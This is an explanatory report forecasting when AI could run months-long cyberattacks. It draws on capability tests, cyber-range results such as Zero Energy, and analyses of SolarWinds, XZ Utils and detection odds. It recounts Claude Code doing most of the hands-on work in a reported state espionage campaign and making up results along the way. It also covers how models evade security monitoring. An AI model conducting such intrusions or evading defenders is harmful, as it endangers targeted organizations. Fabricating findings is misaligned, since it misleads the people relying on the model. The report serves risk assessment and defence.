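| Lifland | the same | median mid-2030 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | within a couple of years |
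| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | median 2040 |
| Surveyed experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2050 |
| Superforecasters | the same | median 2047 |

The two AI Futures dates are from the spring. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the project's timelines slightly shorter.

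Kokotajlo and the surveyed experts differ by more than 20 years partly because they define the milestone differently. Software engineering is one occupation, and programs can check much of the work, whereas the survey's milestone requires AI to surpass strong professionals in every occupation. The survey's medians also assume that this happens this century. Without that assumption, respondents who doubt it would give a later date, or none. The institute asked its questions in April and May, before most of the year's advances in mathematics, which were a major reason for Patel's change of mind.

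In August 2025, Greenblatt's median estimate was that AI would automate research engineering about two years after it could do month-long test tasks 80% of the time. Greenblatt expected automating the rest of AI research to take roughly another three to 18 months. Someone whose beliefs stay fixed could therefore give dates more than three years apart, depending on the milestone.

A loose definition can also make a forecast hard to score. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research was skeptical in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* The forecast period has now begun, and people will disagree about what counts as matching a Nobel Prize winner. In October METR found that AI still needed human help with the most important parts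 of Anthropic's model training, which suggests that AI lacks at least one important skill.

Definitions don't explain the other gaps. Kokotajlo and Lifland work on the same forecasting model and use the same milestone, but their medians are two years apart. Patel and Erdil have similar milestones in mind, but their forecasts differ by about a decade. Patel expects AI development to speed up as mathematics has. Erdil has long argued that the need for experiments and computing power would still hold research back.

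Greenblatt and Kokotajlo had a similar disagreement. Each estimated the chance that horizons would double every 85 days on average, instead of every 170, before AI could reliably do month-long tasks, because each doubling was easier than the last. Greenblatt put the chance at 10% to 15%, and Kokotajlo put it at about 35%. METR's latest doubling time is about 110 days, which is faster than Greenblatt expected but slower than the question required.

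Forecasters disagree partly about whether very long tasks need new skills. Greenblatt thinks that people who can handle a week's work may lack the skills for a project of several months, but that people who can manage several months can also manage years. If AI is similar, the difficult step is the next one, from tasks that take a week to tasks that take a few months.

Cotra considers the possibility that there is no such hard stretch. Debugging one failing test is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but teams routinely split month-long projects into parts. If enough projects can be split cleanly, agents that consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on software of almost any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months.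 How well it works could determine whether months-long attacks become possible soon after two-week tasks or years later.

### Errors in both directions

Several of these forecasters changed their predictions after one or two striking results, and the trend then went the other way. Greenblatt lengthened his timelines after GPT-5, and progress sped up. Cotra raised her forecast after Opus 4.6, but there was less progress over the next ten months than she then expected. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later after the slow progress of 2025, then moved them about 18 months earlier in a single quarter of 2026. At the start of 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

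Forecasters sometimes revise their views without new evidence. In the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster corrected their position after thinking about it more carefully, and said their views weren't very stable on reflection.

Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible, but a median that moves 18 months in one quarter can't be accurate to within a few months. Frequent revision also makes forecasters look more accurate than they are if readers check only the latest version. Readers can learn from Cotra's January forecast because she published percentiles and left the original in place.

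Past forecasts look more accurate when judged by dates than by task length. METR's old trend underestimated task length by a factor of five after 21 months, but its earliest date for month-long tasks now looks only about a year and a half too late, and Greenblatt's date for two-week tasks looks less than a year too late. These are only a few forecasts, all about test tasks, so an error of a year or two in the date forecast for a months-long attack would be unsurprising, even if AI's attack skills kept pace with its programming skills.

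Very few ten-year forecasts can be scored. One exception is a 2011 blog post in which Legg gave a probability distribution for when human-level AI would arrive, with its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028. That forecast has held up unusually well, but people remember it for that reason. A fair test would also need the other forecasts from 2011, including the forgotten ones.

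## Tests of attack skill, from single exercises to simulated networks

Forecasting months-long attacks also requires measuring attack skill directly, because programming ability is only an indirect guide to it. Testers give models self-contained security exercises, have them look for flaws in real software, or let them attack a simulated computer network, known as a cyber range. Each type of test is more realistic than the one before, but also slower and more expensive to build, so there are hundreds of exercises and only a few ranges.

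### Self-contained exercises

Most exercises follow the format of capture-the-flag competitions, or CTFs. The solver attacks a small system built for the exercise and proves success by finding a hidden piece of text, the "flag". A program grades the attempt by checking the flag. The exercises cover skills such as breaking weak encryption, attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code.

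AISI sorts its exercises by how much experience a person would need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, describes levels from "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security, to "expert", which means at least ten years in the field. No model could complete an expert exercise before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Only 8 of the 70 exercises that AISI uses to compare models over time are at the expert level.

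Competitions allow a comparison with people, and they rule out memorized answers because the organizers write new exercises for each event. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered GPT-5 in three competitions. In the most highly rated one, it came 25th of the 368 teams that solved anything, between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. One event is a noisy measure of skill, however, since the team ranked third in the world came 24th. Reworr and colleagues wrote that AI still needed human guidance to combine single exploits into a complete attack.

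RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which people struggled with the harder capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, even with eight hours and a chatbot running one of the best models of August 2025. People with no security expertise can now solve all of those exercises with a coding agent. RAND cautions that tests of attack alone don't measure any help AI gives defenders.

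An exercise is easier than a real attack in one way, because the solver knows that someone has put a flaw in it.

### Time horizons for security tasks

Several researchers have applied METR's time-horizon method to tasks like these. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, used five collections of tasks that would each take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. The horizon was doubling about every five months, and the best models then available succeeded half the time on tasks that would take an expert six minutes.

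Peters called this a rough research note. Its weak point was the human times, many of which were based on competition results. Those results show when a team submitted its answer, not how long it worked. On one exercise that GPT-5 solved, the fastest team took 25 minutes and the median team nearly six hours, but that includes any time spent asleep or on other exercises. Peters later agreed that competition times were less comparable with other human times, and that this could help explain why the horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

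Ten security professionals helped Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, estimate how long 291 tasks take humans. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found that models' 50% horizons have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, had 50% horizons of about three hours.

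Extending the faster Lyptus trend back to July 2025 gives a horizon of about 80 minutes, 13 times as long as the one Peters measured that month. Both used METR's method, so most of the difference must come from the tasks, the human task times and how each tester ran the models. The growth of security horizons is therefore much more certain than their length.

The speed-up in the Lyptus results is also open to the objection Lewis raised about general benchmarks. *Import AI 452*, a Jack Clark newsletter reposted by 4o4 AI, lists the seven public benchmarks the study draws on. Their tasks range from writing single commands to exploiting known flaws in real software, so the longer tasks may simply separate models more sharply.

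AISI bases its estimates on its own exercises and uses stricter conditions. It measures the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time and allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. It got the task lengths by timing people on over a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on this measure.

| Estimate | Models covered | Success rate | Doubling time |
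| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peters, July 2025 | previous five years | 50% | about 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | up to November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |

AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, so no single model accounts for the figure.

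The next two models AISI reported on, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat the trend, but AISI can't say by how much. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and few people have been timed on them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth after AISI lifted the token limit. The models failed too rarely for AISI to estimate their time horizons from the suite. AISI does not know whether the results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

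### How token budgets change the scores

A model's horizon can vary greatly with its token budget. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. The difference is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus found.

Larger token budgets also help on cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its first two ranges, found that performance improved steadily with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase produced a similar gain. Going from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill for this.

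AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old models with new ones. AISI says that without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate their horizons. The limit makes every model look weaker than it is. It may also make progress look slower, because recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did.

An attacker is limited only by money, and an attempt costs little. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. A capped horizon is therefore useful for measuring the trend but a poor guide to what a model could do for someone willing to spend $100.

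### Flaws in real software

Tests on real software are more realistic than exercises because nobody designed the target to be broken. The simplest of these tests use flaws that are already public. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model scored 100% on one such benchmark, ExploitBench, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws during training, or the recent ones may be harder, but we can't tell which from the two scores. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder benchmark.

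FrontierCyber avoids known answers altogether. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, gives a model a piece of current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and a goal whose completion it can verify. It plants no flaw and sets no route. Some challenges can be solved with a known vulnerability, while others may require a new one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation done with OpenAI, compares two models on the same version of the benchmark:

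| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved, out of 226 | 34 | 86 |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and below the Elite level they don't match these models' results. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The total is more informative, with Astra solving two and a half times as many challenges as Sol but still failing most of the set.

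Each success means that the model got past the security of a product people use today. Astra found several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices, including a database system, and Irregular is reporting them to the makers. Astra exploited a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections for the test, so an attack on an ordinary installation would need another flaw.

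Some of this work is longer than anything in AISI's exercises. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an earlier evaluation, Sol found a database flaw that Irregular estimated would typically take an experienced practitioner several days to find and exploit. In another case, Sol had a working exploit five hours after the software's developers added a fix to their public code, and days before they released the fixed version. These are individual successes among many failures, so they don't establish a time horizon. But they show that a model with a low average score can still produce serious results, because an attacker can try it on many products.

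### The first cyber ranges

A range tests whether a model can go beyond finding a flaw to move through a network, keep track of what it has learned and reach a distant goal.

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 computers on four connected networks. The goal is to copy data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how AISI scores partial progress using 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI has estimated that an expert would need about 20 hours, although its earlier paper estimated 14. Its second range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and imitates an attack on an industrial control system. In both ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network, and there are no defenders.

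In August 2024, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones with ten million tokens. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps. The best single run, which used more tokens, reached step 22. Step counts make a model look closer to finishing than it is, because the later steps take longer. An expert would need about six hours for the first 22 steps, or 16 minutes each on average, and about eight hours for the last ten, or 48 minutes each.

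The score doesn't show why a model gets stuck. AISI notes that the model may lack the security skill for the next step or be unable to keep a long plan going.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. In February, the most recent models had averaged fewer than two of Cooling Tower's seven steps. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol then got the best score on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

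Scores rose similarly on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reported that GPT-5.3 Codex, from February, did well on individual tasks but completed none of the scenarios. In the comparison of Sol with GPT-6 Astra, Sol succeeded in 27% of attempts on average and Astra in 59%. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

### Zero Energy

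AISI's first two ranges contained deliberate weaknesses and few of the protections of a well-run company. Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for its offices, network administrators and researchers. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the NCSC helped review the design. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and security software on individual machines (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

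A model starts with a connection to the network but no account on it. To succeed, it has to gain administrator control of the research systems. It gets no hints, and the network has no planted route.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Sol, which had led on The Last Ones, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra was also much faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, with a median run of 15.4 hours and $168, against 42.6 hours and $429. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

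These hours are the agent's running time, not a time horizon. The token count is more useful. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times what AISI allows on its exercises. A test with that limit would have stopped the model long before it succeeded.

AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Constantin says AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

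A model with a 78% chance of success on each run would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But all 12 runs were on the same network, with the same weaknesses, so they are good evidence about Zero Energy and much weaker evidence about networks in general. A range that one model never solves and the next always solves is also of little use for measuring the rate of progress, because it doesn't show how much harder a range the newer model could solve.

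### What Zero Energy left out

A member of the public would have to get around the safeguards that AISI had switched off, and OpenAI has made that harder. *Path to Astra* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. These refusal rates don't show whether a persistent person could complete an attack.

The network also had no security team. Security software ran automatically on the machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts, so a model could spend 15 hours on the network, make mistakes and try again without anyone intervening. At a company with staff on duty around the clock, 15 hours would be long enough to investigate an alert and act on it. The test doesn't show whether the models would have set off alerts that a competent team would have noticed.

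The models also had a better starting position than AISI intended. Because a router was set up incorrectly, they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. AISI had meant those computers to be an obstacle, so the results don't measure how often the models would have got past them.

Zorz gives several more limits from AISI's technical report. Some of Windows' built-in protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The models also only had to gain control of certain systems. They didn't have to find anything valuable there, remove it or stay hidden afterwards.

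Other differences from real networks could have made the test easier or harder than a real attack. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Cloud security tools might have stopped the models, while careless users and neglected systems would have given them more ways in. AISI also points out that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve on these results, so the results aren't an upper limit on what the models can do.

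Because of the safeguards, the missing defenders and the router error, we can't treat "12 out of 12" as a success rate against real companies. But these factors don't explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol didn't, since Sol faced no security team either. The evidence for rapid improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular level of danger.

### Evasion and hardened targets

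Nobody was monitoring Zero Energy, so the best evidence on avoiding detection comes from a set of short tests that Irregular calls Atomic Challenges. One group measures evasion, or avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools.

| Atomic Challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
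| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra never solved two of the 22 challenges. Both must have been evasion challenges, because it scored 100% in the other two groups. In Irregular's earlier evaluation, Sol scored 56% on evasion and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 54%. Sol's score differs between the two evaluations, so only comparisons within each one are meaningful. The evasion score also depends on a small number of tests, since the 22 challenges are split among three groups. Still, two successive comparisons found no real improvement in evasion, while Astra's scores rose on almost everything else.

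Irregular also concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, meaning systems with very strong protection. Differences between the tests may explain why this seems to conflict with Astra's result on Zero Energy, a network that AISI also describes as hardened. Irregular's challenges mostly involve breaking one well-protected product. In a network, an intruder can look for the weakest of many systems and for mistakes in how they connect, and Zero Energy had some protections turned off. A model could plausibly be good at getting through a well-run company's network and still fail against the best-defended products inside it.

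### Comparing security with software

By AISI's figures, horizons have been doubling every 4.2 months for software and every 4.7 months for security. At those rates, software's lead, measured as a ratio, would grow by a factor of 1.5 over two years and about eight over ten. Both factors are small next to the other errors in a forecast, so for short, well-defined tasks, a forecaster can reasonably assume the two skills will keep growing at about the same rate.

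The two measurements aren't fully independent. METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks, and training on problems with checkable answers could raise both trends without improving attacks on a defended network as much.

Security horizons do seem shorter than programming horizons, though. METR put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on programming tasks, and Lyptus put it at about three hours on security tasks. At Lyptus's recent doubling time, security skill would be 11 months behind programming. But GPT-5.3 Codex, which did about as well as Opus 4.6 in the Lyptus study, went from three hours to more than ten when it had more tokens, so much of the apparent lag could come from the token budget. Measuring the real gap would require testing the same models with the same budget on both kinds of task.

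Neither trend covers every skill an attacker needs. The skills AISI names for its exercises, such as finding vulnerabilities, breaking encryption and attacking websites, are for breaking into systems. A doubling time for those skills can't be used to estimate how quickly models are learning to avoid detection. On Irregular's tests, Astra completed multi-stage attacks more than twice as often as Sol but was no better at avoiding detection.

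## What an attack lasting months demands

People use "a months-long attack" to mean three things: an operation that would take skilled people months of work, one that lasts months on the calendar with much of that time spent waiting, or many short attacks whose hours add up to months. A time horizon measures only the first, and only when later steps depend on earlier ones, so the phrase has that meaning in a forecast built on time horizons.

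An AI could do the work far faster than a person but might have to wait just as long for other people to act. An agent working around the clock at ten times a person's speed would finish 1,000 hours of human work in just over four days, but it couldn't hurry a company's next software release or make a stranger trust it sooner. A thousand one-day attacks on different companies add up to about four years of full-time work, but each needs only an agent that can handle one day's work. Together they could do more damage than a single long operation, and they would be possible sooner.

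### Where the time went in two long operations

In the SolarWinds operation, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into a Texas software company and hid a backdoor, or secret way in, inside updates to its network management product. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a review by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, dates the first break-in to as early as January 2019. An earlier GAO summary, *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, put it in September 2019, so the start is the least certain part of the timeline.

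The other operation targeted XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux systems rely on. Someone using the name Jia Tan volunteered on the project for more than two years before adding a backdoor. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs the operation from the project's records. The paper gives its length as 2.6 years, but the dates it gives are 2.4 years apart.

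| Operation | Phase | Dates | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SolarWinds | Break-in and preparation | January to October 2019 | 9 months |
| SolarWinds | From a test with harmless code to the real backdoor | October 2019 to February 2020 | 4 months |
| SolarWinds | Backdoor spreads through updates | February to June 2020 | 4 months |
| SolarWinds | Further spying on selected customers, until discovery | June to November 2020 | 5 months |
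| XZ Utils | Jia Tan contributes and gains trust | October 2021 to December 2022 | 14 months |
| XZ Utils | Jia Tan helps run the project | December 2022 to February 2024 | 14 months |
| XZ Utils | Release with the backdoor, until discovery | February to March 2024 | 5 weeks |

Writing the XZ backdoor probably took very little of those 29 months. Przymus and Durieux report that only eight of Jia Tan's changes to the project were malicious and that most of the contributions were documentation and translations. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches under the same name across several projects. If each took two hours, which is only a guess, they add up to 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

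A coding agent could write 500 patches in days. But the maintainer was a volunteer with little time, who had to read them and come to rely on whoever sent them. A stranger who sent them all in one week would also have looked odd. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make this kind of operation cheaper, but it may not become much shorter.

Waiting also takes fewer resources for an AI than for a person, because an agent that stops for six weeks uses no computing power. Better models may arrive in the meantime. If an operation as long as the one against XZ Utils began today, it would end in May 2029. At the latest pace, the time horizon would double eight times by then, so the model that started the operation wouldn't need to be capable of finishing it.

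The SolarWinds attack probably took far more labor. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the company believed at least a thousand skilled engineers had worked on it, according to Defense One's *Tech exec to Congress* (2021). Microsoft based that estimate on the engineering steps involved. If a thousand engineers each spent just one 40-hour week on the attack, the total would be 40,000 hours.

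An AI would not necessarily need a 40,000-hour horizon. A thousand people must have done much of the work in parallel, and Senator Marco Rubio said the attackers used separate infrastructure and methods for each victim. The longest chain of dependent steps could have been a small fraction of the total work, but no public account gives enough detail to calculate its length.

### Abilities beyond coding

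Someone running a long operation has to remember for months what they are trying to achieve, what they have told people and what the target might have noticed. Jia Tan answered users' questions, handled releases and reviewed other people's code while working towards a hidden goal. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent doing the same would have to rely on its own notes, and a mistake in them could mislead it for weeks.

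An AI carrying out such an attack would also need good judgment without quick feedback, which METR found to be a weakness of current models. If nothing happens after an intruder's latest move, the defenders may not have noticed, or they may be watching to learn more before they act.

The target can also change. On 29 February 2024, five days after the first XZ release with the backdoor, a developer proposed an unrelated change to another program that would have defeated the attack. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) mentions speculation that the attacker knew about the change in advance and hurried. The backdoor was also causing errors that other developers had begun to notice, and the attacker released a revised version on 9 March. An agent in that position would have to realize that two years of preparation might soon fail, then decide whether to rush, adapt or give up.

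Language models already write fluent and patient messages. Keeping up one believable identity for two years, with people who may compare notes or ask for a call, is a different skill that METR's time horizons don't measure.

The cost of running the model isn't a serious obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, cost $168 for 15.4 hours. At that rate, running it continuously for 26 weeks would cost about $48,000. An attack also needs servers and accounts that last for months, and any supplier that becomes suspicious can close them.

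People could fill the gaps in an agent's abilities, but the operation would then no longer be autonomous. Using the agent might also save them less effort than expected. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that an AI needing half as many human interventions would probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention would take more work.

### One hundred steps in a row

Suppose an operation has 100 steps, and an agent succeeds at each one 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

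0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to 90%. With 1,000 steps at 99% each, it falls to about one in 23,000.

These figures assume that one failure ruins the operation. When an agent is writing a program, it can usually undo a failed change and try again. If it gets one retry at a step, and the retry has its own independent 99% chance, the step fails only once in 10,000 attempts. But an agent can't take back a message that made someone suspicious, and it may get only one chance to use a flaw before defenders fix it. The overall chance of success therefore depends heavily on how many steps allow a retry:

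| Steps with no retry, out of 100 | Chance that all 100 succeed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 60% |
| 100 | 37% |

An agent with the same error rate could thus be excellent at long programming projects and poor at long attacks.

The calculation overestimates how much retries help if the agent fails both times for the same reason. GPT-5, for example, failed every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks near its 50% horizon, so retrying them didn't help. If half of all retries fail, the chance that an agent allowed one retry per step completes 100 steps drops from 99% to 61%.

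Assuming that steps fail independently can also make the odds of success look too low. If one operation in 100 goes wrong at every step and the other 99 never fail, each step still succeeds 99% of the time, but 99% of operations succeed instead of the 37% that independence implies. Real operations probably fall between these extremes, since a model that understands a network well is likely to do well at many of the steps on it.

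### The chance of staying undiscovered

An attacker can do every step correctly and still lose if someone notices. If discovery ends the operation, and the chance of discovery each week is w, the chance of lasting n weeks is

(1 − w)ⁿ

An intruder has a 59% chance of going undetected for 26 weeks if the weekly chance of discovery is 2%, and a 6% chance if it is 10%.

If the risk of detection depends on time spent on the network, an AI that finished in a week would face one week of risk instead of 26, so speed could help an attacker a great deal. But if the risk depends on the number of actions, working faster doesn't reduce it, and a burst of activity may be easier to notice than the same actions spread over months.

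SolarWinds went undiscovered for about 22 months, or 95 weeks. For an operation to have an even chance of lasting that long, the weekly chance of discovery must be about 0.7%. But SolarWinds is famous partly because it lasted so long, and intrusions that defenders stop in the first week rarely get much publicity. Estimates based on well-known cases would therefore understate the chance of discovery.

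The formula also assumes that every week is equally risky and that surviving one week reveals nothing about the next. Neither assumption held for XZ Utils. Jia Tan did mostly ordinary work for two years, so there was little to discover. Less than five weeks after the release with the backdoor, a developer at Microsoft discovered it, partly by luck, while investigating why logging in was using an unusual amount of processing power. The release never got past the testing stage, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

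Discoveries at different victims aren't independent either, because one victim can warn the rest. GAO reports that nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers could have received an affected update, though the company estimated that the attackers compromised fewer than 100. One was FireEye, a security company. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that FireEye put almost 100 people on the investigation and found the backdoor only after exhausting every other lead. FireEye's discovery exposed the operation against the other victims.

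Using the same backdoor against many victims raises the risk of discovery. If each of 100 victims has a 0.1% chance a week of finding it, the chance that at least one does is almost 10% a week. The whole operation has a 7% chance of lasting 26 weeks, compared with 97% for an operation with one victim.

Discovery may not end an operation completely. Mandia said that these attackers "sort of evaporated like ghosts" once a victim could detect and stop them, but only until their next operation. GAO warned that they might have kept undetected access.

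### Two organizations and nearly the same attack

Defenders can greatly change the weekly chance that an attack is discovered. In August 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published the results of attacks that its own staff, called a red team, had simulated on two organizations at their request. The team used nearly identical methods against both. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes the results.

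At Organization A, a government body, the team got in, gained broad control and reached sensitive systems without anyone stopping it. The security staff received alerts but didn't respond, because thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and the organization's departments worked too separately.

At Organization B, a water utility, the team got into three computers. The security staff isolated the computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The team then tried another approach, with help from employees who knew about the exercise, but failed again.

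Those employees then gave the team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed the break-in, so that it could test the rest of the network. The team reached sensitive business systems and cloud accounts, but the defenders caught it again on its way to the systems that control physical equipment.

WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary for water companies, concludes that CISA's red team eventually took full control of both networks. At the utility, the team did so only after the organization let it back in, whereas a real intruder would have had to find another way in. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) makes the order of events clearer, reporting that one security center stopped the simulated intrusion within minutes.

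WaterISAC thinks the utility did better because its staff knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act quickly, not because it had more money. The utility still had serious weaknesses, including passwords stored as readable text, and the team reached every employee's cloud email.

These exercises tested human attackers, so they don't show how an AI would have done. But even the fastest successful run on Zero Energy, which had no defenders, took 16 times as long as the utility's slowest response.

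Two volunteers can't show how common each kind of organization is, but the difference between them affects how likely an intruder is to go undetected for months. Suppose half of all organizations never notice an intruder, and the other half have a 20% chance of noticing one each week. The average chance in the first week is 10%. If every organization had a 10% chance each week, an intruder at a randomly chosen one would have a 6% chance of lasting 26 weeks. With the mixture, the chance is 50%, and almost every intruder still undetected after 26 weeks is in an organization that never notices.

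CISA also runs longer exercises that measure this more directly. In one exercise in early 2023, its team targeted a federal agency without warning and imitated a foreign state's operation to find out how long an intruder could stay on the network.

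## Attacks carried out with AI so far and who can mount them

The public record of attacks run mostly by AI goes back only to the autumn of 2025. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which can see how people use its Claude models but not what they do by hand or with other developers' models.

### A spy campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

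Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as whether to start attacking a target and which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes.

The percentage shows how much labor the attackers saved. If people did a tenth of the work, each could run about ten times as many attacks. But a forecast of months-long attacks depends more on how long Claude worked between approvals, which was a few hours in these examples.

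The operations themselves lasted longer, because Claude kept track of its progress across sessions over several days. Anthropic saw signs that the group then passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. Those teams would have handled any months of staying hidden, and Anthropic doesn't say whether they used AI.

Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, and it would be a bigger obstacle in a long operation. However, the models involved are now more than a year old.

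### Doubts about the estimate

Several academics questioned how much Claude had done. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90% figure because linking the phases of an attack without human checks remains difficult. She described the campaign as a hybrid, with AI coordinating the work under human direction. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought much of the account was plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but worried about how much of the coordination the AI had done.

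Live Science concluded that the warning is the same whether Claude did 50% of the work or 90%. But each attacker can do twice as much as before at 50%, and ten times as much at 90%.

Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests to Claude. Those records would miss most of the work that people did elsewhere, such as checking results by hand, so if the estimate is wrong, it is probably too high. AISI's tests also partly support the skeptics. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months after Anthropic detected the campaign, completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps in an undefended simulated network, so a model from 2025 would probably have needed people's help to complete a whole operation.

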